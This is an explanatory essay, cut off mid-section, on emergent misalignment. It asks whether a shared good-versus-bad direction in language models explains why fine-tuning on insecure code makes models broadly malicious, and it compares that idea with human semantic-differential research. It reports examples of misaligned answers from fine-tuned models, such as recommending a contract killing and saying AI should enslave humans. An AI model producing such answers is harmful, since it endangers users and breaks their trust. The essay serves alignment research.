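# Does a shared good-versus-bad direction in language models make value changes spread across domains?

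## What the question asks and what it rests on

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it one task, and developers expect its behaviour on other tasks to stay much the same. But when researchers trained a model to write insecure code in 2025, it began to praise Nazi ideology and recommend hiring a hitman in answers to unrelated questions.

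One explanation is that a language model represents good and bad along a single direction that many subjects share. Insecure code lies towards the bad end, as do cruelty, lying and reckless medical advice, so training a model to write insecure code also pushes it towards the others. If that is right, bad examples that slip into the training data for one subject could make a model worse in general, and developers could improve it in general by adding good examples in one subject.

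### The original experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. *Nature** published the article on 14 January 2026, and a preprint of the first results had circulated since February 2025. In each task, a user asked for ordinary programming help and the response was code with a security hole, with no comment or warning. For instance, one user asked for a function that copies a file, and the code copied the file and then changed its permissions so that anyone on the machine could alter it.

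After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding tasks held back from training. Betley and colleagues then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. One published answer suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might cause wooziness. Another suggested a contract killing to a user who had had enough of a husband. A third, responding to a request for philosophical thoughts about AI, stated that AI should enslave humans. A GPT-4o judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did.

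The 20% figure is for GPT-4o on those eight questions. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, reached about 50%, while the effect nearly vanished in weaker models. It also shrank on other questions. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, a referee pointed out that on 48 further questions, which the team had fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The team replied with much higher figures for GPT-4.1 and argued that the existence of the effect mattered more than its exact size. That seems fair for a first demonstration, but 20% should not be treated as a general rate.

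The same referee thought the result unsurprising because the insecure code might have just switched off refusal, which Andy Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 to be controlled by a single direction. The evidence is against this explanation. The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, and they gave their bad answers to innocent ones. Models that the team had deliberately trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly malicious.

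The effect also doesn't depend on the safety training that companies give their assistants. Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model trained only to continue text and code. Because the model answered every question with code, they put the questions inside a template for a web application. The model often gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, but not after fine-tuning on secure code. They warn that insecure programs and malicious answers are hard to tell apart in this setting. Still, if a shared good–bad direction causes the effect, a model can apparently learn it from ordinary text, before anyone trains it to be good.

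Newer models vary widely in how much bad behaviour increases after fine-tuning. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour. As in the original work, they counted only answers that scored above 50 for coherence, and classed those that scored below 30 for alignment as misaligned. They then divided each rise in the rate of misaligned answers by the largest rise possible, so a model going from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average, at 0.565. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, averaged 0.079 and 0.001. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests, so some of its score may reflect incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B's low score may partly reflect its unusual architecture, much of which the fine-tuning method left unchanged.

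*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is brittle. Its experiments at first suggested that a few good examples correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of that rapid correction turned out to come from a difference in response length. So a theory of emergent misalignment has to explain a real effect that is strong in some models, weak or absent in others, and sensitive to details with no obvious moral content.

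### The explanation under test

Betley and colleagues did not establish the cause. They mention the hypothesis that the same internal features drive many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens one of these features produces many kinds of harm.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had proposed a bolder reading of the result in the week the preprint came out. He wrote that it suggested all good things, including secure code, were "getting tangled up with each other as a central preference vector". On this reading, the model had a "central good-evil discriminator", and the fine-tuning had retrained the model to be evil. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected Yudkowsky's posts in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

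This claim goes further than a set of shared harmful features, because it posits a single vector that runs from bad to good and covers competence as well as morality. Yudkowsky thought it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because developers could then influence all of a model's alignment by working on any part they could see. He had not predicted the result, though, and he called his reading extremely speculative and expected these traits to separate in much more capable systems. He also noted that a model retrained towards evil can still speak English, so its basic abilities cannot be all that entangled with its alignment.

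Karl Smith, another commenter in the same exchange, read the evidence more narrowly. Training on insecure code did not produce the effect when the user had asked for insecure code, which suggested to him a vector for doing what is good *for the user*. That would still be a central direction, but a narrower one than good versus evil.

### Directions in two dimensions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. In real models each list has thousands of numbers. In a toy model with only two, every activation is a point on graph paper.

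Suppose the toy model's activations average (3, 2) over sentences about kind acts and (−1, −1) over sentences about cruel ones. Subtracting the cruel average from the kind one gives (4, 3), an arrow from cruel to kind. Its length is 5, so dividing by 5 gives a *direction* of length 1, d = (0.8, 0.6). Researchers find directions in real language models the same way. *Value Entanglement* (2026), for example, built a morality vector from the difference in mean activations between 48 sentences describing good actions and 48 describing bad ones.

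*Projection* is how far an activation reaches along a direction. For a new sentence with activation a = (2, 1), multiply the matching numbers and add:

a · d = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2

The kind average projects to 3.6 and the cruel average to −1.4. The midpoint is 1.1, so the new sentence falls on the kind side.

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression, fitted to labelled examples, that predicts a property from activations. In the toy model it might learn the rule "kind if the projection exceeds 1.1". The direction found by fitting can differ from the one found by subtracting averages. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fitted a regression that used the original model's activations to predict how evil a fine-tuned model's answers would be. When they paraphrased the questions or added random tokens, the fitted direction tracked the resulting changes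 better than a direction made by subtracting averages in all six comparisons.

*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose true and false sentences differ in the toy model along (1, 0). The cosine with d is 0.8, so a push towards kindness is also largely a push towards truth. If grammatical and ungrammatical sentences differ along (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine with d is 0, and a push along d does not affect grammar. Two random directions in two dimensions often point roughly the same way, but in 4,096 dimensions their cosine is almost always within 0.05 of zero, so even a moderate similarity in a real model needs some explanation.

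*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its behaviour changes. Take 3d away from (2, 1) and the activation moves to (−0.4, −0.8), which projects to −0.8, on the cruel side. The experimenter then checks whether the model's output has become crueller. *Ablation* removes the direction altogether:

a − (a · d)d = (2, 1) − 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.24, −0.32)

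Ablating a direction d from an activation sets the activation's component along d to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. Soligo (2025) used ablation to make misaligned models behave well again, and defines it as projecting the direction out of the residual stream. The residual stream is the running total of activations that every layer reads from and adds to.

### Four claims in one

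An *evaluative axis* is a direction with good at one end and bad at the other, supposed to be shared by unrelated domains. The idea that such an axis explains emergent misalignment bundles together four claims:

1. The direction exists. Some vector in the model's activations separates good from bad, at least in one domain.
2. It spans unrelated domains. The vector that separates kind from cruel also separates secure from insecure code, true from false, sound from reckless advice.
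3. The model uses it. Moving the activations along the vector changes what the model does.
4. Training acts through it. Fine-tuning on narrow data moves the model along the vector, and that movement produces the broad change in behaviour.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. *Value Entanglement* found that projections onto its morality vector correlated with people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. That is good evidence that a moral direction exists, but on its own it doesn't show whether the same direction has anything to do with code. A model could keep a separate direction for each subject, all perpendicular to one another, and each would pass a test like this one.

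A direction can also span many domains without affecting the model's output. Activations carry plenty of information that the model never uses, and a probe can detect it. Experimenters have to intervene on the activations to find out whether a direction affects the output. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) first swapped activations between runs to locate the layer that carries positive or negative sentiment. That did not establish that the layer holds a direction that can be used for steering, so the experimenters also tried steering, which shifted neutral prompts towards positive sentiment. On the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* similarly argues that a model can have a concept of goodness without that concept driving its behavior. It also doubts that the direction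 really represents goodness, and suggests that it may give too much weight to social consensus.

The easiest step to skip is showing that training acts through the direction, not just that the model uses it. Steering a model along the direction can make it behave badly, which shows that such a push is enough to cause bad behaviour. It doesn't show that fine-tuning on insecure code pushes the model the same way. A better test blocks the direction during fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports such a test on a small set of directions. Broad misalignment was 0.0%, against 27.5% when the experimenters blocked a random set of the same size. This is strong evidence that training can act through a few particular directions, but it leaves open what those directions represent. The experimenters identify them with a persona, the character whose words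 the model is producing, and not with good and bad in general.

### Three rival explanations

Domingues and colleagues say the cause of emergent misalignment is unresolved, partly because supporters of each explanation have tested it on different models, data and code. The shared-direction explanation has three main alternatives.

The model may adopt the character of a villain, who behaves badly on every subject. Betley's team leaned toward this explanation in the *Peer Review File*, where they wrote that the features that matter most are specific ones, such as a "toxic persona", rather than generically negative ones.

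Alternatively, several separate directions may happen to shift together, with no common axis behind them. Consistent with this, Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the original eight questions and found that in 68% of the pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20. If the models had moved along a single axis, those with the same overall rate would most naturally have the same profile. The finding is some evidence against a common axis but doesn't refute it, since each dataset could also shift the model in its own way.

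The effects of training may instead spread to whatever resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues saw signs of this when their insecure-code models misbehaved more on questions that called for an answer in the form of code. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the original model's activations, and found that the fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. They picked the best layer for each model and averaged the questions in small groups, both of which make the correlation look stronger, though the pattern held across many layers. An evaluative axis alone doesn't explain why distance would matter that much.

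## How a shared direction could spread a narrow lesson

Bad behaviour can spread from one subject to another if a language model's behaviour in both depends partly on the same direction. The model does not have to reach any conclusion about good and evil. A toy model, invented for illustration and far simpler than any real network, shows why this happens and how much spread to expect.

### The toy model

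Suppose that how badly the model behaves on training example j is a single number: the projection of its activation x onto a direction wⱼ. Call wⱼ the readout for that example, and give it three parts:

wⱼ = a g + c k + e uⱼ

The direction g appears in the readouts of every domain and points towards bad. The direction k appears only in the training domain and might represent something like the form of Python code. The direction uⱼ is specific to example j. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and a² + c² + e² = 1, so each readout also has length 1. This makes a², c² and e² the shares of the readout that each part supplies.

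Fine-tuning on n bad examples raises wⱼ · x for all of them at once. The quickest way to raise the total is to shift x along the average of the n readouts:

s = a g + c k + (e/n)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

Averaging leaves the g and k parts at full size because every training example contains them. It shrinks the part peculiar to each example to 1/n of its size.

Behaviour on any example changes by the projection of s onto that example's readout. For a training example, that is

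wⱼ · s = a² + c² + e²/n

In an unrelated domain the readout is w′ = a g + c k′ + e u′, where k′ and u′ are perpendicular to everything in the training data. Only the g parts match:

w′ · s = a²

If a² = 0.3, c² = 0.3, e² = 0.4 and n = 10, the trained behaviour changes by a² + c² + e²/n = 0.64. Behaviour in the unrelated domain changes by a² = 0.3, or 47% as much. A new example from the training domain changes by a² + c² = 0.6, or 94% as much, so an ordinary held-out test would show that the model had learned the lesson almost perfectly.

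Now suppose the training examples have nothing in common except g, so that c = 0 and e² = 0.7. The trained behaviour changes by 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37. The unrelated domain again changes by 0.3, which is 81% as much. The good–bad direction supplies the same share of each readout as before, so the lesson is broader only because the examples share nothing else that training could strengthen. A shared direction therefore predicts some spread, but the amount depends on what else the training examples have in common.

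These percentages are also cosine similarities. If two models learn from different domains, their average shifts have a cosine of 0.47 in the first case and 0.81 in the second, although single readouts from the two domains have a cosine of only 0.3. So two fine-tuned models can shift in very similar directions even if the shared direction accounts for less than a third of what controls their behaviour on any one question.

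### What real training examples have in common

In real data, k seems to stand for the kind of task more than for the topic. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), and fine-tuned a separate model on bad answers from each of the twelve combinations. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For example, a model trained to give bad medical tutoring showed more misalignment when tutoring in finance than when summarising medical texts.

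The format of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a new format while keeping their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into Python functions. This lowered misalignment by 52.5% on average, and advice caused more misalignment than code. The usual test questions look more like requests for advice than requests for code. In the toy model, questions that share k with the training data change by 0.6 and other questions by 0.3, so one would expect a drop of this kind when the training data no longer shares a format with the test questions.

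The toy model also suggests that bad data from several domains should teach a broader lesson than the same amount from one, because the k parts partly average out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by splitting a fixed total of about 230,000 tokens across four domains. The results provide weak support at best. Training on the mixture raised the probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained updates did, but the difference was only about a tenth of the total effect. The answers the models actually generated were inconclusive. The four-domain model gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, against an average of 15.4% for single domains, but that difference could be chance, and a mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%.

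### Is the arithmetic realistic?

The toy model assumes that effects add up and that the readouts stay fixed during training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work often assumed fine-tuned models stay close enough to the original for a linear approximation, without measuring how close. Some evidence suggests the assumption is reasonable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes how training on one example affects a model's answer to another. The effect depends on how similar the two examples' gradients are, meaning the changes each would make to the model's weights. In a network that reads handwritten digits, this similarity stayed fairly stable throughout training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in language models. The more the activations for training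 and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them.

The most direct evidence for the arithmetic comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. It measured the overlap between the first step of training and a change that would make the model favor misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The overlap for each question predicted how far the model's preference moved over the next 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80.

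The evidence gives less support to the idea that g means good versus bad. A first training step on harmless chat overlapped slightly more with misaligned answers (a cosine of 0.0233) than a first step on insecure code did (0.0192). When the same code was framed as either insecure or educational, the difference was about 7% of the overlap that both had. Most of what the training data shared with the unrelated questions was therefore something other than badness, and the experiments don't establish what it was.

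### Chimpanzees, gorillas and onions

The general argument is much older than language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compares two ways a network could store concepts. In a local scheme, each concept has its own unit, so learning that chimpanzees like onions changes the chimpanzee unit's connections but not the gorilla unit's. Any generalisation needs extra machinery. In a distributed scheme, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and similar concepts have overlapping patterns. Learning about chimpanzees changes the connections of units that are also part of the gorilla pattern, so the network generalises the fact to gorillas. Perpendicular patterns would prevent this, but the network would then no longer generalise automatically.

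They also explained how such a network can learn a narrower lesson. Suppose each ape's pattern has one part common to all apes and another specific to its species. When the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it links liking onions to both parts, because one example doesn't show whether the fact holds for all apes. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections detach liking onions from the common part. The network then predicts less strongly that gorillas like onions, though the prediction may stay stronger than it was before the network learned about chimpanzees.

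The toy model behaves the same way. With the first set of numbers, suppose we add just enough training in two other domains to keep behaviour there unchanged. The smallest shift that does this changes behaviour in a fourth domain, which received no training, by 24% as much as in the originally trained domain, down from 47% without the added training. If a shared axis causes emergent misalignment, good examples from a few subjects should partly protect subjects that the training data doesn't cover.

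Hinton and colleagues' argument shows that overlap produces spread, but not that insecure code and cruelty overlap in a language model. That depends on what the model learned. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) did find direct evidence that overlap matters in modern models. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, they report that moving a word along one direction of meaning affects its position along other directions in proportion to their cosine similarity with the first. Hinton and colleagues also noted that learning may change the patterns themselves, and therefore how later lessons generalise, which the toy model leaves out.

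### Must values be low-dimensional?

A different argument tries to show that good and bad ought to come down to a few dimensions. The LessWrong post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants by watching what they do. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had derived a number m of demonstrations that is enough to learn values with D dimensions:

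m ≥ 2D / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2D/δ)

Here ε is the tolerated error, δ is the chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the person plans. With a 10% error, 95% confidence and planning about 100 steps ahead, learning values with ten dimensions requires about 120 million demonstrations, and learning values with a thousand dimensions requires about 21 billion. The post concludes that human values are learnable only because evolution limited motivation to a few dimensions. If so, text written by humans would reflect those few dimensions, and a model trained on the text might well learn them too.

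The calculation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, but a cleverer learner might need far fewer. It overestimates what people need, since children learn values without watching 120 million demonstrations.

One reply to the post cited emergent misalignment as further evidence that values are simple, because a single direction, or a few, seems to control a general concept of evil. Another commenter answered that a model probably also has only one or a few directions for "elephant", yet nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number. The direction gives a number for how strongly the model represents something as good, but what counts as good is stored in all the weights that compute that number. I think this objection defeats the inference from a single direction to simple values, but it doesn't weaken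 the shared-axis explanation, which needs only a common scale.

The same commenter doubted that evolution's narrow channels are part of the explanation, since any effective learner favours simple solutions, and a brain with simple rewards can still learn complicated values from complicated experience. Someone conceded in a further reply that the argument concerns evolved creatures and that an AI may have no such channels. Perhaps the most useful suggestion in the thread is a compromise in which generic goodness is just the largest of several dimensions, probably fewer than ten, and the smaller ones represent subtler ideas of the good. This is a guess, but researchers can test it.

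### What each explanation predicts

The alternatives to the shared-axis explanation include a villainous character, separate directions and resemblance to the training data. A fourth is that fine-tuning wears away the helpful assistant that earlier training built. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that safe behaviour in many domains depends on shared directions, and that narrow fine-tuning suppresses or reverses them. The explanations differ on four questions that experiments can answer.

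| Explanation | Does harmless "bad" data spread? | Does good data spread? | Does removing one direction stop the spread? | Does spread fall with distance from the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared good–bad axis | Yes, if the model rates it as bad | Yes | Yes | At first, then it levels off above zero |
| Villainous character | Only if it suggests a bad character | Yes, through a good character | Only if one direction carries the character | Little or not at all |
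| Lost assistant | Yes, and neutral data might too | Yes, by restoring the assistant | No, but restoring one might | Little or not at all |
| Separate directions | Depends on the dataset | Depends on the dataset | No | No clear prediction |
| Resemblance | Only as more of the same harmless behaviour | Yes, mostly nearby | No | Yes, towards zero |

Harmless data is a good test because its answers can be bad without being harmful. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff found that training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, made several models broadly misaligned, and traced the effect to the tastes being unpopular. This result is hard to explain by simple resemblance between the training data and the misaligned behavior, because the data contains nothing dangerous to imitate. A shared good-versus-bad direction predicts the result,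 but it might also be explained by the models adopting a character who is contrary about everything.

The effects of training on good data also spread, but a shared direction isn't the only possible explanation. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with no previous safety training to respond well to one kind of request, such as those involving harassment. It became safer in general, including on kinds of request that they had filtered out of the training data. Many of the training answers were refusals, so the model may have learned to refuse more widely. They also wrote the training answers from four ethical standpoints, and each model adopted the views associated with the standpoint it was trained on. A single axis from good to bad can't represent four versions of good, so something more specific must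 have spread too.

Repairing a misaligned model looks even easier. In Askin and colleagues' experiments, good examples from almost any combination of task and topic brought misalignment close to zero, whichever combination had caused it. The toy model treats good and bad lessons alike, so it doesn't explain why the task mattered for the bad lessons but hardly at all for the good ones. This difference would be easier to explain if the repaired model were returning to its earlier behavior. However, the effect of response length in *An Emergent Mirage* is a reason for caution about quick repairs.

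In the toy model, ablating g after training should abolish the spread to unrelated domains and leave 0.34 of the 0.64 change in the trained domain, or 53%. Real results don't fit this prediction well. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing its small set of directions from a model after it had become misaligned took away only 36% of the broad misalignment. Blocking those directions throughout training prevented all of the broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour.

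The effect of distance is hard to interpret. Li and colleagues argue that a villain should be equally evil everywhere, and they compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. Averaged over four models, the correlation between distance and evilness was −0.745 after fine-tuning and −0.082 with the prompt. But the correlations with the prompt varied widely, from −0.663 in one model to +0.693 in another. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe a character that training selects and refines, which need not behave like one that a prompt produces. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that their account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be.

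A decline in misalignment with distance from the training data doesn't refute the shared axis either. In the toy model, spread drops from 94% to 47% at the edge of the training domain and stays there. With several partly shared directions, for format, task and topic, spread would fall gradually. The predictions differ only far from the training data, where some misalignment should remain if there is a shared axis but disappear if spread depends only on resemblance to the training data.

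## The good–bad factor in human ratings of words

Psychologists found a general good–bad dimension in human judgments decades before anyone looked for one in language models. A language model could have learned it from the human text it was trained on.

The main evidence comes from the *semantic differential*, a rating method that Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). A person rates a concept, such as TREE, on several seven-point scales with opposite adjectives at the ends: good–bad, happy–sad, large–small. The middle position means that both adjectives fit equally well, and the others mean that one adjective fits slightly, quite or extremely well. According to the book's figures, quoted in Darnell's *A Technique for Determining the Evaluative Discrimination Capacity and Polarity* (1964), people make 10 to 20 ratings a minute, and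 if they repeat the form immediately, the two sets of answers correlate at 0.85.

### From many scales to a few factors

Ratings on different scales tend to go together. *Factor analysis* is a family of methods for replacing many correlated scales with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Suppose people rate four concepts on three scales from −3 to +3, with these invented results:

| Concept | Kind (+) or cruel (−) | Clean (+) or dirty (−) | Strong (+) or weak (−) |
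|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Lily | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Tyrant | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Maggot | −1 | −3 | −2 |

Kindness and cleanliness correlate at 0.6, and strength correlates with neither. The simplest method for finding factors, principal component analysis, rescales the ratings on each scale to have a variance of 1, then finds the direction along which they vary most. Here that direction gives kindness and cleanliness equal weights of 0.71 and strength a weight of 0. It accounts for 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 of the total variance of 3, or 53%. The second factor is strength, which accounts for 33%. The third is the difference between kindness and cleanliness, which accounts for the remaining 13%.

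Most researchers would call the first factor goodness. The firefighter's score on it is 0.71 × 3 + 0.71 × 1 = 2.8. The lily also scores 2.8. People rated the firefighter as mainly kind and the lily as mainly clean, but a general factor doesn't capture that difference.

### Evaluation, potency and activity

In one study from the 1957 book, 100 students rated 20 concepts on 50 scales. Across their studies, Osgood's team found three main factors: *evaluation* (good–bad), *potency* (strong–weak) and *activity* (active–passive). Evaluation was by far the largest, explaining about a third of the total variance, while potency and activity each explained less than a tenth. *Reward Is Assessed in Three Dimensions That Correspond to the Semantic Differential* (Fennell and Baddeley, 2013) reports that the three factors together usually account for about half of the variance.

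These factors might have been peculiar to American students or to English adjectives, so Osgood spent much of the 1960s and 1970s testing them abroad. Heise (2014) describes the method in *Cultural variations in sentiments*. In each of 21 communities, local people supplied adjectives for 100 familiar concepts, such as mother, danger and thunder, and then the opposites of those adjectives. This gave each community 50 scales in its own language, on which 200 teenage boys rated the concepts. Osgood's team put all 1,050 scales into one factor analysis and found evaluation, potency and activity again, with scales from every community on each factor. Translation from English can't easily explain this result. A later atlas extended the ratings to 620 concepts and 30 cultures, but the raters were still all teenage boys.

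The project's data disappeared after Osgood fell ill, except for a printout Heise had bought, which covered 17 cultures. He treated each culture's rating of a concept as a point in three dimensions and measured the distances between cultures. The typical distance was 1.1 to 1.2, slightly more than the step from "slightly good" to "quite good". A few concepts produced much larger differences. German and Malaysian boys were 5.0 apart on wine, and Iranian boys rated God, prophets and capitalism much more favourably than Yugoslav boys did. Cultures can evidently share a good–bad scale and still disagree about where some concepts fall on it.

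### Quick judgments, halos and a common currency

People also seem to evaluate things without trying to. In 1986 Russell Fazio and colleagues showed people the name of something they liked or disliked, followed 0.3 seconds later by an adjective that they had to classify as good or bad. People answered faster when the adjective matched their feeling about the first word, at least if that feeling was strong. This effect, called *affective priming*, suggests that evaluation is fast, though part of it may have come from the first word preparing people to press the "good" or "bad" key. *Affect and Intellect in Judgments* proposes that everyone makes effortless judgments based on feeling, but that people differ in how much they also look for reasons.

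In the *halo effect*, a good impression of one trait improves judgments of others. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson demonstrated it in 1977 with two filmed interviews of a lecturer with a foreign accent, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. This is the closest human parallel so far to a narrow lesson that spreads, because changing one trait changed judgments of unrelated ones. But the students judged only one man, and the study measured their opinions rather than their conduct.

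The halo effect doesn't fully explain how people judge each other, either. *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces* compared first impressions of faces with ratings of personality. Controlling for how positive each impression was overall weakened the correlations between the two, but the pattern for approachability and dominance stayed largely the same.

A third line of evidence comes from choices. Someone deciding between a walk and a coffee has to compare very different things, and many neuroscientists think the brain does this by converting both into a *common currency* of value. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues scanned people's brains while they made purchasing decisions about food, other goods and gambles for money. Activity in one area of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, rose with the value people placed on each of the three. That supports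 a shared scale for how much people want things. It's weaker support for a scale that also includes honesty or cruelty, which the experiment didn't test.

Fennell and Baddeley connect this idea to the semantic differential. They propose that a word's evaluation summarises how often the thing it names has come with good rather than bad experiences. To test this, they searched blogs for roughly 1,000 words. For each word, they counted the posts that also contained one of eleven good words, such as "honest", and the posts that also contained one of ten bad words, such as "cruel". They then divided the good count by the sum of both counts. The result correlated with people's evaluation ratings at 0.57 on one search engine and 0.56 on another.

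It's doubtful that these counts measure reward, since they might only record how people write about things. That hardly matters for language models, because the result still shows that simple patterns in ordinary text predict a good part of people's evaluations. A later survey of 1,750 people let researchers compare human ratings directly with models' embeddings.

### Does the choice of scales create the factor?

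A factor analysis can only find dimensions that its scales measure. Suppose we add a heavy–light scale to the three-scale example, and it correlates at 0.8 with strong–weak and at 0 with the other two. Potency then captures 1.8 of a total variance of 4, or 45%, and goodness captures 1.6, or 40%. Goodness is no longer the largest factor, even though the ratings on the original three scales haven't changed.

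This happens with real questionnaires. *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* found a strong general factor, which might be evaluation, in every personality inventory it examined except one deliberately worded to be less evaluative. In another inventory, a model with an evaluative factor fitted a version with the most evaluative items better than a version with the least evaluative ones.

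Still, good–bad factors appear even where the scales seem to have little to do with goodness. In *Exploring Tactile Perceptual Dimensions Using Materials Associated with Sensory Vocabulary*, people touched samples of 120 materials and rated them on 26 pairs of adjectives. The good–bad scale had a loading of 0.95 on the first factor, meaning the two were almost perfectly correlated. Many of the other scales, such as pleasant–irritating, were also evaluative, but slippery–sticky had a loading of 0.80 on the same factor.

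Smells provide a stricter test because their labels are descriptions such as "apple" and "sulfurous", with no good–bad scale among them. *What an odour descriptor corpus can and cannot measure* (2026) first found a leading factor that explained only 3.2% of the variance. A method better suited to yes-or-no labels raised this to 21.2%, and the factor ran from pleasant to unpleasant. It correlated moderately with measured pleasantness (0.47 in absolute value), and the second factor was nearly as large. So valence can emerge even without a good–bad scale, but it doesn't necessarily dominate.

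A more awkward problem is that the same ratings can support different axes. In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings of about 20,000 English words for valence, arousal (close to activity) and dominance (close to potency). The three scores were supposed to be independent, but valence and dominance correlated at 0.49. The first axis, which they called goodness, explained 55.6% of the variance, and the second, which they called aggression, explained 35.3%. With only three scores per word, an average axis would explain 33%, so the figure for goodness is less impressive than it looks.

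Dodds and colleagues then rotated these two axes by 45 degrees to get power and danger. "Success" scores 0.76 on power and about zero on danger, while "murderer" scores 0.68 on danger and little on power. On these axes, good words are powerful and safe, and bad words are weak and dangerous. They argue that power and danger fit the way people actually use words better than goodness and aggression do. Any 45-degree rotation of two principal axes splits their variance equally, so the equal split between power and danger isn't evidence for the new axes. The ratings still vary most along goodness, but this doesn't establish whether goodness is also the direction that matters psychologically.

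### Scales that change sides

Osgood and his colleagues knew that a scale's meaning can change with the concept being rated, which they called *concept–scale interaction*. Darnell illustrates it with invented ratings of PROFIT and LOSS. A large profit is good and a large loss is bad, so size correlates perfectly with goodness for one concept and perfectly with badness for the other. Pooling the two sets of ratings gives a correlation of zero, so a researcher who looked only at the pooled ratings would conclude that size is unrelated to goodness.

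Darnell tested how common this is by asking people to rate the best and worst imaginable examples of 20 concepts on 75 scales. Earlier studies had classed 46 of these scales as non-evaluative. On 44 of those 46, people agreed significantly about which end was better for at least some concepts. With 20 concepts per scale, some scales would have shown such agreement by chance, but probably not nearly all of them.

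Narrow sets of concepts can also merge the three factors or split evaluation into several. *Passive victim* had people rate the labels applied to women who were raped, using 15 pairs of adjectives. Evaluation, potency and activity merged into a single factor that explained 46.1% of the variance in English and 44.5% in German. In *Two Types of Factors in the Analysis of Semantic Differential Attitude Data*, Mayerberg and Bean (1978) had 311 education students rate six mathematical concepts, such as algebra and statistics, on 14 scales that were all supposed to measure evaluation. The scales split into several factors. Valuable grouped with useful, easy with simple, and clear with intelligible, while good–bad formed its own factor.

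One reply is that Heise argued in 1969, as Mayerberg and Bean note, that artifacts of method might produce some concept–scale interaction. The other is that Mayerberg and Bean analysed differences between people rating the same few concepts, whereas Osgood's factors came mostly from differences between widely varied concepts. Someone who finds algebra useful but hard may still rate nearly everything else along a general good–bad line.

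The second reply is that the good–bad scale does not change in the PROFIT and LOSS example; only the property that makes something good does. The same is true of language models, since good code and good medical advice have little in common on the surface.

### One dimension or two?

Feelings don't always fit a single good–bad axis, on which anything that becomes better also becomes less bad. In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen argued that mood has two main, nearly independent dimensions: positive affect, which includes feeling excited and alert, and negative affect, which includes feeling distressed and afraid.

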